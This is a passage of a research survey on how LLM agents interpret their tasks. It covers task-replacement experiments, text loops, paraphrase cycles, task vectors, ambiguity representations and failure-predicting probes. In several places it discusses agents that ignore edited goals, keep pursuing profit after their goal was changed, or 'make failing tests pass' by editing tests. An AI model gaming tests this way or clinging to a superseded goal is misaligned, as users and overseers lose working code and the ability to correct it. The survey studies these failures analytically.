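Liu and colleagues replaced the task description with "xxxx" in a study of 400 decision points from runs in three simulated environments. In ALFWorld, an agent moves household objects by text command; in ScienceWorld, it performs experiments; and in WebShop, it buys products that match a request. The models saw the original history, the current observation and the available actions, and could either act or ask the user a question.

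The researchers also sorted the decision points by whether the context suggested a specific next step. For example, opening the safe is the obvious next step for an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, but an agent that has only picked up the phone still has to choose where to take it. The table shows how often GPT-5.6-Sol acted across ten responses at each point. The first column also includes points that fitted neither group.

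| Environment | All points | Context suggests a next step | Choice still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 81.3% | 99.7% | 28.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 36.7% | 60.2% | 1.8% |
| WebShop | 94.6% | 100% | 89.2% |

In ALFWorld, the model almost always acted when a next step was obvious and usually asked for the task when it wasn't. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, acted in more than 90% of responses in every environment.

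Models often acted even when they acknowledged that requirements were missing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted in 960 of its 1,000 WebShop responses, and in 920 of those it acknowledged the missing requirements. A second model judged that all 920 actions depended on those requirements.

But an agent without a task description may still have an interpretation of its task. In one WebShop run, the agent had just selected grey curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that it had no stated goal, then bought the curtains, "assuming 'grey' was the intended constraint (otherwise why click it?)". It used an earlier action as evidence about the task, as in the simple Bayesian model. The histories came from runs with a task, so they contained clues to it. The "xxxx" test therefore can't distinguish an agent that ignores the task from one that makes a reasonable guess about it.

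In a related experiment, Liu and colleagues made the instructions incomplete or contradictory. One ScienceWorld task originally specified a red box for results above 150°C and a green box for results below. The edited version replaced both with "the box". Agents could ask for the missing rule, but across all models and environments they asked nothing in 82% of episodes. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate in ScienceWorld fell from 84% to 52%, and it asked nothing in 59 of the 62 episodes where it failed only with the edited task. The agents usually settled the ambiguity without asking, but each episode shows only one choice, and a model might choose differently on another attempt.

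### Replacing the task

A complete but different task gives a cleaner test, because the agent no longer has to guess. For 458 decision points, Liu and colleagues wrote a new task that made the originally recorded next action wrong. They replayed each environment to confirm that the agent could still complete the new task from that point. They then sampled five responses at each point and measured how often the model took the old action anyway:

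$$A=\frac{\text{responses that repeat the old action}}{\text{all responses}}$$

The seven models in this test had 3 to 32 billion parameters and did not include GPT-5.6-Sol. At first they rarely repeated the old action. Qwen3-8B did so in 0.6% of responses in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and 7.4% in WebShop. The researchers then trained each model to imitate recorded runs in one environment at a time, always with the complete task description. After 800 training updates, Qwen3-8B's rate was 14.3% in ALFWorld, 6.6% in ScienceWorld and 12.0% in WebShop. Ministral-8B's rate in ALFWorld rose from 6.0% to 55.0%. The rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment.

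Training by imitation may cause this because a model can predict a recorded action in more than one way. To predict a purchase, it can compare the product with the user's request, or it can check whether every option has a selection, since a purchase usually follows. Both methods predict the recorded purchase equally well, so training doesn't penalise a model for ignoring the request. Training by trial and error had a similar effect on Qwen3-4B, whose rate in ALFWorld rose from 1.4% to 12.6%.

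Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by training Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that restated the task before every action, but the rate still rose. In the earlier example from this experiment, the agent restated its task but put a phone in a drawer instead of the safe. The drawer was the phone's destination in the original run. The replay confirmed that the agent could have walked to the safe, opened it and put the phone inside. An agent's accurate statement of its goal is therefore weak evidence that the goal guides its next action.

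The researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when a model computes a new one. They gave the models fixed responses and averaged the attention from each response to the tokens of the task description. During training, attention to the task generally fell and attention to the current observation rose. This doesn't prove that the model uses the task less, because later tokens can carry information that the model has already taken from the task. The replacement test measures the model's use of the task more directly.

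These results challenge the case for switching because an agent with no stable interpretation of its task can appear to switch between two. Suppose a coding agent works on the program whenever it sees an error message and edits a test whenever it has just opened a test file. Its record could alternate between long blocks of repair actions and long blocks of pass actions, and a two-state hidden Markov model might fit it well. The states would correspond to what the agent had last seen, not to interpretations of "make the failing tests pass".

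An agent that repeats an old action after its task changes may still be pursuing the old task, or it may only be responding to the context. A researcher could distinguish the two by adding a cue for an action that fits neither task. Suppose the old task was to put the phone in the drawer, the new one is to put it in the safe, and the agent starts beside an open shelf. An agent still pursuing the old task would walk back to the drawer, while one responding to the context would put the phone on the shelf. The same test could help explain why some models kept pursuing profit after Menon and colleagues edited their goal.

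### Training a model to use its task

Liu and colleagues' remedy compares how well a model predicts the same recorded response under the correct task and under a similar but wrong one. Let $L_{\text{src}}$ be the average prediction loss per token with the correct task and $L_{\text{rep}}$ the loss with the replacement. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the method tracks

$$\rho=\frac{L_{\text{rep}}}{L_{\text{src}}}$$

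and adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss when this ratio falls below its initial value $\rho_0$:

$$\text{penalty}=0.3\,\max(0,\ \log\rho_0-\log\rho)$$

For example, suppose the losses begin at 1.0 with the correct task and 1.5 with the wrong one, and training reduces them to 0.20 and 0.22. The model now predicts the response much better, but the ratio has fallen from 1.5 to 1.1 because the task makes less difference. The penalty is about 0.09 and disappears if the ratio returns to 1.5.

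With this method, Qwen3-8B repeated old actions less often and completed more tasks of types that were not in its training data. Its average success rate rose from 42.5% to 47.6%, while Qwen3-14B's rose from 47.1% to 52.6% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 36.8% to 40.1%. In ScienceWorld, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 32.3% of episodes after training with similar replacement tasks, but in only 24.7% after training with random ones, about the same as after ordinary training.

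The remedy could also help diagnose why an agent appears to switch between readings. If it removed the apparent switches, the agent was probably neglecting the task. It should help less with an agent that uses its instruction but reads it in two ways, because the penalty does not favour either reading.

### Disturbing a text loop

Researchers can also disturb the context without changing the instruction. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had GPT-4o mini continue a short text, added the continuation to the text and repeated this for 30 steps. In the main experiment, the loop kept only the most recent 12,000 characters. At step 15, Kaplanski inserted a passage from a late step of another run, then compared the result with an undisturbed run from the same starting text.

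To describe where a run was, a separate model converted the last 4,000 characters of the text into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar content had similar lists. Standard algorithms reduced each list to ten numbers and sorted the results into 12 clusters. Kaplanski treats these clusters as basins, although they are only groups of similar texts and not basins in the mathematical sense. Kaplanski calls a loop "attractor-like" if it passes at least three of four tests, such as whether runs revisit earlier regions more often than expected by chance, but does not claim that the model has attractors in the classical sense.

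Two undisturbed runs from the same starting text ended in different clusters 35% of the time. Inserting 50 tokens into one run of each pair raised this rate to 51%, and inserting 400 tokens raised it to 67%, close to its plateau. Random variation therefore accounted for about half of the 67%. Off-topic passages had almost no effect, so the content of the insertion mattered as well as its length.

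Most of these changes were not direct, lasting moves from one cluster to another. With insertions of 400 tokens, 69 of 200 runs changed cluster immediately. Of those, 32 (16% of all runs) ended in the new cluster, 13 ended in the original one and 24 ended in a different one. The 16% figure depends on how finely the algorithm divides the texts. It was 10% with four clusters, and 40% with a method that set the number of clusters automatically.

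Lasting change was much more common when the loop kept its full history than when its memory was bounded. With full history, about half of the runs left their original cluster immediately after a 400-token insertion and were outside it at the end. After a 1,500-token insertion, 75% to 80% did so. With bounded memory, Kaplanski reports 36% for the same measure at 400 tokens, although the counts above work out to 28%.

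How long the inserted passage stayed in the context can explain the difference. With bounded memory, the loop deleted the passage within 10 to 15 steps, and the model could no longer respond to it. With full memory, the passage remained until the end. A run may therefore return to its earlier course because the passage is gone, or stay away because it is still there, and neither outcome requires an attractor.

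Longer runs weakened the evidence that larger insertions lead to less stable clusters. With full memory, 51% of runs stayed in the specific cluster they had entered after a 1,500-token insertion, compared with 32% after a 2,000-token insertion. When Kaplanski continued the runs to 80 steps, the figures were 53% and 46%, and the difference was no longer clear. Part of the original gap arose because the text just after the insertion consisted largely of the inserted passage.

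In another version of the loop, each output replaced the whole context. Almost every insertion appeared to change the run's course, which was inevitable because the inserted passage became the entire context for the next step. When the model saw the passage once but the loop kept the model's own output, only 12% to 32% of runs changed course. Compaction similarly replaces an agent's context, so a change in behaviour straight after compaction may have more to do with the summary's contents than with the model's tendency to switch.

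GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and Kaplanski repeated parts of the work on only one other model, GPT-4.1 nano, which is also small. The main loop also had no goal beyond continuing the text. A change of cluster could mean a new topic or style, and a coding agent can switch from writing about databases to writing about user interfaces without changing how it interprets its task.

### Paraphrases that alternate

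Repeated paraphrasing produces a more regular pattern. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), models paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the result, for 15 rounds. The wording soon began to alternate. In one example, a sentence beginning "In this way, the filibuster serves as a safeguard" became "In this manner, the filibuster acts as a protection", then changed back almost word for word.

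Wang and colleagues measured how closely each version $T_{i+2}$ resembled $T_i$, the version two rounds earlier:

$$\tau=\frac{1}{M-2}\sum_{i=1}^{M-2}\bigl[1-d(T_{i+2},T_i)\bigr]$$

Here $M$ is the number of rounds, and $d$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one version into the other, scaled between 0 and 1. For English sentences, $\tau$ ranged from 0.60 for Llama-3-70B to at least 0.86 for the Qwen2.5 models. A high value doesn't prove alternation, since a text that never changed would score 1. But when the researchers compared every pair of rounds, they found that the odd-numbered versions resembled one another, as did the even-numbered ones, and that the two groups differed.

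The alternation persisted when the researchers raised the temperature, changed the wording of the prompt at random or used a different model in each round. When they altered 5% of the text after every round, replacing words with synonyms lowered $\tau$ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62.

This looks like a return to an attractor after a disturbance, but $\tau$ can't confirm it because it compares versions only two rounds apart. Even if the small edits accumulated and slowly moved the text away from its original pair of wordings, each version could still resemble the one two rounds before. A stronger test would alter the text once, wait several rounds and compare the result with the pair of wordings from before the change.

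The instruction probably causes much of the alternation. A paraphrase has to differ from its input, and the previous version is already a good paraphrase of the current one. When Wang and colleagues also showed the models the previous version and required a paraphrase that differed from both, the models cycled through three versions. The length of the cycle therefore depended on which versions the model had to avoid. Each wording also lasted exactly one round, whereas a percept or an interpretation of a task can last an irregular number of seconds or steps.

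Agents that repeatedly revise their own work could be prone to alternating between two versions. Repeated requests to polish a text gave a $\tau$ of 0.86. A coding agent that had to keep improving its patch might likewise alternate between two versions without changing its reading of the task.

### Conversations between models

Long conversations between two models tend to take on a character that depends on the models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each response into a vector and subtracted the average for its topic, so the result reflected style and behaviour more than subject matter. When a model debated a copy of itself, its responses moved from a shared starting region towards a region typical of that model.

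Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like by analogy. They scored how separate each model's region is by dividing the average squared distance between its final responses and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own final responses. They interpret a score above 1 as a sign that the regions are separate, and the eight models they scored ranged from 1.50 to 4.08.

The score has to exceed 1, however, whether or not the regions are separate. Let $W_A$ and $W_B$ be the average squared distances of each model's final responses from their centre, and $D$ the distance between the two centres. The average squared distance between the two sets is $W_A+W_B+D^2$, so the score is

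$$S=\frac{W_A+W_B+D^2}{W_A}=1+\frac{W_B+D^2}{W_A}$$

Two models with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored lower. Repeated runs give better evidence, as selected debates reached similar regions with three different random seeds. Models also still moved towards distinct regions when Ko and Geiping removed the instructions to support or oppose the topic.

When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's region, though not equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and influenced its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. The final responses usually lay between the two models' regions. In perception, such blends indicate weak competition between interpretations. If each region were an attractor with a high ridge around it, a model should mostly stay in its own region or move fully into its partner's. The partner's messages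 continued throughout the debate, so these experiments don't show whether a model would return to its own region once they stopped.

The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports a similar pattern in conversations with no debate topic. Models talked to themselves for 30 turns after open invitations such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." Each model's conversations ended in roughly the same way after all five opening prompts.

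Agents with a definite task may be less prone to such patterns. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, each model in a chain rewrote the text it received from the one before. Texts moved more strongly towards particular properties when the instructions were open-ended than when they were constrained.

Other evidence suggests that small disturbances can grow. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly altered a model's numerical representation of a prompt and tracked the resulting text and activations. Runs that began close together separated in sudden jumps, although they stayed within a limited range. They compare this behavior to that of chaotic systems such as the Lorenz equations. An abrupt change in a run could therefore come from a tiny earlier difference, even if the model does not have two stable interpretations of the task.

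### Agents told to change tasks

In all these experiments, researchers looked for changes that nobody had requested. In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead told coding agents to move between unfinished tasks. Each of their 200 main tasks came in several stages. In one condition, the agent received the stages one after another. In the other, it worked on four other tasks from the same software project between stages. Every task had its own copy of the files, but all the requests and actions were in a single conversation. A typical interrupted session contained 15 moves between copies and three returns to the main task.

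Interruptions lowered all seven agents' success rates on the main task, by 6 to 15 percentage points each and 11.5 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 52.5% to 38.0%. Some agents confused the requirements of different tasks or lost track of what they had done. When one agent was about to submit its main task, it planned to also collect changes from the other tasks' folders.

Interruptions from the same part of the project reduced success by 8.1 points, compared with 14.9 points for interruptions from elsewhere. If agents failed because they carried on with the wrong task, the more similar tasks should have caused the larger drop. This result doesn't rule out confusion, because related work may have given the agents useful knowledge and the two groups contained different main tasks. Session length could also have reduced success. Interrupted sessions processed 4.5 to 11 times as many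 tokens, and Chang and colleagues did not compare them with equally long sessions on a single task.

A program that managed the context removed most of the drop in success rate that interruptions caused. It showed the agent mainly the history relevant to its current task, with a summary of progress on that task. In interrupted sessions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate rose from 31.5% to 47.0%, slightly above its rate without interruptions, and GLM-5.3's rose from 43.0% to 48.5%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from what the context contained. The results don't show how strongly an agent resists a change of task, because the researchers scored only the final code and did not record which task's requirements guided each action.

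### Return and hysteresis

A true attractor should draw a system back after a small disturbance, and two competing attractors should produce hysteresis. None of these experiments tests for hysteresis, because none strengthened the case for one behaviour in small stages and then weakened it again. Paraphrasing comes closest to showing a return, but the researchers measured the return over two rounds while they were still altering the text. In Kaplanski's loops, 69 runs changed cluster immediately, and 13 of those ended in their original cluster. To judge whether something drew them back, we would need to know how often undisturbed runs end in the cluster they occupied just before step 15.

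Testing an agent is harder because a change to its context can affect every later step. A researcher could insert a note that favours the pass reading, let the agent take a few actions, then delete the note and restore the files but keep the record of the agent's actions. Suppose the odds initially favour repair by 9 to 1, the note multiplies the odds of the pass reading by 27, and each pass action triples them. If the researcher deletes the note after one pass action, the odds favour repair by 3 to 1, but if the researcher waits until after four, they favour pass by 9 to 1.

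An agent that updates its beliefs in this way would tend to return to the repair reading after a brief disturbance but keep the pass reading after a longer one. An agent that follows only its latest observation would return to the repair reading in both cases if that observation supported it. The researcher would also have to run the test starting from the pass reading, because an agent with only one stable reading could recover from every disturbance and never switch.

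## How models represent an input with two readings

When an agent switches to a second reading of its task, the model might have represented both readings from the start, or it might have worked out the second one later from the text in its context. Researchers have looked for signs that models represent two readings at once when they process short prompts, ambiguous sentences and ambiguous pictures, but not when they work as agents on long tasks.

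### A task as a vector

A model that infers a task from examples forms a compact internal representation of it. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found this representation by moving activations from one prompt to another. In the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the task is to name a colour. Their method has three steps:

1. Give the model the examples with an unrelated last query, such as "Plum →".
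2. Record the vector at the final arrow in a middle layer.
3. Give the model only "Corn →", and replace the vector at the arrow in the same layer with the recorded one.

The recorded vector, called a task vector, largely replaces the examples. Across 18 simple tasks, seven models given the vector instead of examples kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither, they reached only 10% to 20%.

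Hendel and colleagues also tested inserted vectors that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. In one test, the examples showed the model how to pick the last item in a list, but the vector came from a prompt about picking the first. The model picked the first item 78% of the time. Across three such pairs of tasks, it followed the vector in 77% to 95% of cases.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular attention heads, the components that move information from one token's position to another. They first averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. They then scrambled the examples in a prompt so that the answers no longer matched the questions, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the correct answer gained in probability. In GPT-J, a model with 448 heads, they selected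 the ten with the largest effect. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

$$v_t=\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\bar a^{\,t}$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of selected heads and $\bar a^{\,t}$ is a head's average output on task $t$. Adding this vector about a third of the way through the layers raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences, where GPT-J completed phrases like "The word 'x', means" with an opposite 55.2% of the time, up from 1.5%.

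*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if the model performs nearly as well with it as with examples, and better than with no examples. GPT-J's 57.5% falls short of that standard, because Todd and colleagues tested only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so the score to match is 100%.

A task vector may also be closer to an example than to a general rule. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that it acts as one combined example, a weighted sum of those in the prompt. If the combined example has input $\tilde x$ and output $\tilde y$, the simplified model in their analysis answers a new query $x$ with

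$$\hat y\propto\tilde y\,(\tilde x^\top x)$$

The bracketed term is a single number, so every answer is a multiple of $\tilde y$. A single vector should therefore fail on tasks whose answers point in many unrelated directions. Dong and colleagues built such tasks from one-to-one mappings and confirmed the failure in real language models. Inserting several vectors into prompts that already contained examples improved performance on a range of tasks.

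The same task can also have more than one vector. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares two methods of selecting ten heads, which agreed on only two heads for one language task, yet the best vector from each selection scored 0.40. Agents usually receive written instructions instead of examples, and *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends function vectors to instructions. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that different ways of prompting lead to different task representations. A change of vector during a run would therefore not prove that the agent had changed its reading.

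### Prompts that mix several tasks

If a prompt contains examples of several tasks, a model can give substantial probability to the answers for more than one of them. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, call this task superposition. One of their prompts contained addition examples with answers in digits, English, French or Spanish, 20 of each, in random order. For the query "91 + 83 →", Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11.

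The probabilities did not match the equal shares of examples in the prompt, and preferences varied by model. For example, Llama-3 70B preferred digits, while Qwen-1.5 72B preferred English words. Within the Qwen-1.5 family, larger models generally included more of the correct answers among their most likely outputs, and their probabilities came closer to the proportions in the prompt.

Superposition doesn't depend on training with mixed prompts. Xiong and colleagues trained a small network to copy one character from a string of eight, and all the examples in a training prompt copied the same position. When they gave it a prompt in which half of the examples copied the second character and half copied the sixth, the network gave each answer a probability of about 0.5.

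They then extracted task vectors from mixed prompts in Llama-3 8B. With examples of two tasks, the vectors lay roughly on the line between those of the separate tasks, at a position that depended on the share of each. To test whether position on this line could produce superposition, they inserted weighted averages of two tasks' vectors:

$$V_\lambda=\lambda V_A+(1-\lambda)V_B$$

The model gave probability to both answers. But it gave irrelevant answers more probability than after a real mixed prompt, and the probabilities followed $\lambda$ less closely. Averaging therefore reproduces superposition but doesn't fully explain it.

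An intermediate vector doesn't show that the model represents each task separately. If a task vector is a weighted sum of examples, as Dong and colleagues propose, a prompt with a share $\lambda$ of examples from task A will automatically produce a vector close to $V_\lambda$. Stronger evidence for separate representations comes from *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), which studied small networks trained to predict sequences, each generated by one of a fixed set of chains. Applying a simple decoder to the networks' task vectors showed that they represent the probability of each chain given the sequence so far. The Bayesian theory of in-context learning requires these probabilities, which keep the alternatives distinct.

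That result may depend on having a fixed list of tasks. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses three common tasks, which make up nine tenths of the training data, and a pool of rarer ones. A network can memorise every task if the pool is small, but has to generalise from the context if the pool is large. The possible readings of an agent's instruction rarely form a fixed list, so a model may represent them differently.

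Superposition usually ends once the model writes its first token. Xiong and colleagues report that the model then tends to continue with a single task, which they call generation collapse. For example, an answer that begins with a French number word would normally continue in French. Randomly sampling the first token therefore selects one of the tasks the model was representing in parallel, much as an early action can commit an agent to one reading.

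A mixed prompt is only partly comparable to an ambiguous instruction, because it shows the model that the task varies from one example to the next. Suppose a model has seen 20 examples each of tasks A and B, and chooses between them in proportion to the examples seen. If it answers the next query with A, 21 of the 41 examples are now A, so the probability of A on the following query rises only from 50% to 51%. Over a series of queries, the model's choices would be almost independent of each other and would look random. An instruction such as "make the failing tests pass" normally has one intended meaning throughout, so a single action that reveals the model's interpretation should affect later choices much more.

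### Two ways to parse a sentence

Ambiguous sentences come closer to the question, because only one of the two readings can be right. In the fragment "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is what the politician signed if a comma comes next, but the subject of a new clause if "was" comes next. Such fragments begin garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards one structure and then turn out to have another.

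Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for features that favour each reading. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. To estimate how much a feature matters, they multiplied its activation $a$ by the slope of the model's preference:

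$$\text{effect}\approx a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $m$ is the difference in probability between the two continuations, and the product approximates how much $m$ would change if the feature were set to zero. For better accuracy, they averaged the slope over several values between zero and $a$.

In Pythia-70m, a very small model, they found 65 influential features for sentences like the one about the politician and 155 for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", which can end there or continue with "was". They labelled the features by hand after studying the texts that activated them most. Many in the early layers responded only to a particular word, such as "the". Some in the later layers responded to subjects, objects or the ends of clauses, and these distinguish the two readings.

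On ambiguous fragments, more than half of the features for each reading were active on average. If each fragment had activated features for only one reading, the two averages would add up to at most 100%, so at least some fragments must have activated features for both readings at once. A separate classifier that predicted grammatical relations from the activations also gave moderate probability to both readings in every layer but the last.

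Hanna and Mueller set the features by hand to test whether they affect the model's predictions. In the politician sentences, Pythia normally prefers the comma. When they switched on the subject features at "bill", switched off the object features and moved the end of the clause to the verb, the model preferred "was". The opposite changes reversed its preference in the guitarist sentences. Changing the same number of random features had no such effect. The result held on a larger set of almost 8,000 sentences of each type.

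The results for a larger model, Gemma-2-2b, were less clear. Its preference also reversed in the guitarist sentences, but the probability of a full stop rose only from 0.000005 to 0.004, so the model probably favoured some other continuation. The features also explain only part of the models' behaviour. Hanna and Mueller measured how much of a model's preference the selected features could reproduce alone, where 1 means all of it. The features scored 0.20 for the guitarist sentences and 3.48 for the politician sentences in Pythia, and 0.07 and 0.23 in Gemma. The 3.48 probably means that the selection missed many features that favour the comma.

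In an experiment with follow-up questions, Gemma represented both readings of a sentence but made little use of those representations when it later answered questions about it. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means that the boy who received the chicken smiled, the researchers asked whether the boy fed the chicken. Gemma answered 83.3% of such questions correctly for one sentence type and 70.9% for the other. But the features that mattered for its answers had almost no overlap with those that had distinguished the readings, and changing the earlier features barely affected its accuracy.

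Later work on garden-path sentences shows that standard sparse autoencoders can miss a reading that is present in a model's activations. These autoencoders treat each token's activations as independent of the others, but Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that up to 80% of the variation in a token's activations can be predicted from the previous 500 tokens. They designed an autoencoder that separates this predictable part from what the current token adds. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, standard features grouped the words according to the misleading structure, while the predictable part grouped them correctly. The test compared how similar the words' representations were and did not intervene to measure effects on the model's predictions. Hanna and Mueller's positive finding is less vulnerable to the limitations of standard features, because they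 changed the features and observed the effect.

Parallel parsing might also explain why unexpected continuations surprise language models less than they surprise people. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) examines the hypothesis that models keep more parses at once than people do. Suppose a word has a 50% probability under the correct parse and 0.1% under the misleading one. If a model gives the correct parse a weight of 20%, the word's total probability is about 10%. If the model had discarded that parse, the probability would be 0.1%. If the hypothesis is right, limiting the number of parses a model can keep should make its predictions more like people's.

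### One picture, two animals

Pictures allow a more direct comparison with human perception. The duck-rabbit is a drawing of a head that looks like a duck facing one way or a rabbit facing the other. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) showed it to five models from the LLaVA family. These models use an image encoder to convert a picture into tokens that a language model can process. Because the models may have seen the famous drawing in training, the researchers also generated 50 new images, called visual anagrams, that look like a duck at one angle and a rabbit when turned 90 degrees.

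They asked each model to list every animal in the image, then added up the probabilities of the most likely continuations, grouped by how many animals each one named. They tested most visual anagrams at the angle where the model gave duck and rabbit equal probability. They separately asked how many objects the image contained. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Image | Probability of counting one object | Share of continuations naming several animals |
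|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 0.88–0.99 | 0–7% |
| Visual anagrams | 0.88–0.99 | 0–12% |
| Duck and rabbit side by side | 0–0.03 | 98–100% |
| Raven and bear | 0.18–0.94 | 0–51% |

The models readily listed two animals when a picture contained two, so when they named only one animal in an ambiguous picture, it wasn't from a general reluctance to make lists. In the raven-bear picture, each animal can be the figure or the background. Three models were less certain that this picture contained one object, and they gave 43% to 51% of the probability to naming both animals. The other two were confident that it contained one object and named only one animal.

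To test this link, Takatsuki and colleagues inserted single image tokens from the side-by-side picture into the model's input for the ambiguous one. A few of these tokens made the model more likely both to count two objects and to continue its answer with "and". Exclusivity therefore seems to depend partly on whether the model represents one object or two. Telling the two LLaVA-1.5 models that there were two animals also raised the share of answers naming several to between 37% and 56%, so exclusivity isn't a fixed limit.

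Changes to either the image or the question could bias which animal a model reported. Rotating the duck-rabbit slightly changed the preferred animal, and a red circle near the duck's beak or the rabbit's mouth favoured that animal. Adding "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter" to the question favoured the rabbit. Such hints worked only when the image supported them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, hints about the first letter raised the probability of the suggested animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 on ambiguous pictures, but to between 0.03 and 0.05 on pictures that showed only the other animal.

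Inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scores for "bird" and "rabbit" both rose from about layer 20 and competed until the final output. Some image tokens carried evidence for the bird and others for the rabbit, and zeroing the tokens for one animal nearly eliminated it from the answer. Rotation and the red circle changed the balance between the two groups of tokens. Text hints, by contrast, had most of their effect through the processing of the text itself. The researchers had expected the hints to change which image tokens the model attended to, but this explained only about 3% of the effect.

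Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, found a similar pattern in a related model. Features for both interpretations were active in the image encoder for 50 of 69 ambiguous images, so the choice between them seems to occur later, in the language model. Strengthening the rabbit features in the encoder changed 33% of captions for images that the model normally described as a duck. The same method never changed the caption for pictures that could show a young or an old person, although the encoder usually represented both. An active representation of the alternative is therefore not always enough for it to appear in the output.

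None of these experiments tested for alternation. Takatsuki and colleagues point out that their models encode the picture once and then produce a report, whereas a human viewer keeps looking. If a model names a duck in one answer and a rabbit in another, it may have randomly sampled a different token from an unchanged representation. The researchers suggest studying models that can zoom in on parts of an image themselves, and rotating the picture in one direction and then back to look for hysteresis.

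### From parallel readings to a later switch

A model that represents two readings in parallel gives both some weight at the same moment, while a model that alternates shifts the weight from one to the other and back. A vector averaged over many steps or prompts could lie midway between the readings in either case, so telling the two cases apart requires a separate measurement for each context. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) takes a step in this direction by computing a function vector for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts.

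Representing both readings in parallel could still make a later switch possible. In the language models that run agents, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the text before it, so nothing the agent does later can change the activations at its instruction unless the program edits or shortens the context. If those activations represent both the repair and the pass reading, both remain available for the rest of the run, and a switch requires only that later steps draw more on the neglected one. Unlike in adaptation, the representation of the neglected reading at the instruction stays constant, so something else in the run would have to determine when the switch occurs.

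The model may also not need a stored alternative, because the instruction is still in its context and it can interpret the words again. Gemma answered Hanna and Mueller's follow-up questions with little help from its earlier features, which is a reason for caution about assuming that agents rely on a stored reading. To test whether an agent does, a researcher could identify features for the pass reading, suppress them only at the instruction's tokens, and run the agent many times from the same saved point. If the agent switched to the pass reading less often than it did when random features were suppressed, the early representation was probably contributing to the switches. If it switched just as often, it was more likely to be constructing the second reading from later text, such as error messages and its own failed attempts.

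## Tracking the task inside the model during a run

Researchers have to examine a model's activations at every step of a run to see its interpretation of a task change. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. Probes have been used to track an agent's task, its surroundings and its risk of failure, but nobody appears to have tracked two interpretations of the same task. Other researchers have looked for hidden states in the activations without deciding in advance what they should mean.

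### Probes that predict failure

*Goal-Drift Probes* (2026) describes linear probes for a Qwen2.5-7B agent in ALFWorld, a household simulation. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One probe identified the agent's task with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the different tasks) of 83.4%. Guessing among ALFWorld's six task types would score about 17%.

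Another probe predicted three steps ahead that a run would fail, with an AUC of 0.989, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one 98.9% of the time. On separately collected runs, the AUC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Longer runs are more likely to fail, so the probe might have relied on run length. But after the researchers removed all the information about the step number that a linear method could find, the AUC was still at least 0.939 in every layer.

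They also found a separate direction in the activations for each kind of failure. The cosine between any two directions was at least 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They conclude that the agent has a single "about-to-fail" axis. As a rough guide to what this leaves out, suppose that each direction $d_i$ combines a shared part $u$ with a part $e_i$ of its own, all of length 1 and at right angles:

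$$d_i=\sqrt{s}\,u+\sqrt{1-s}\,e_i,\qquad d_i\cdot d_j=s$$

A cosine of 0.79 then means that the shared part makes up 79% of each direction's squared length, and the remaining 21% is specific to one kind of failure.

If agents failed by switching to a specific competing interpretation, the direction in which their activations shift should depend on that interpretation. If an agent started cooling an egg instead of heating it, its activations would shift towards those typical of cooling tasks, while cleaning the egg would produce a shift in a different direction. A mostly shared direction fits better with agents losing track of the task, because agents with different tasks could all do so in a similar way.

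However, the shared direction doesn't rule out competing interpretations. Each direction summarises many runs, so shifts towards different interpretations could partly cancel out, leaving only what the failures have in common. The task probe's mistakes would be more informative. If its output was steadily "cool" before the agent carried its egg to the fridge, that would suggest a competing interpretation, whereas if its output was spread over all six task types, the agent would more likely have lost track of the task.

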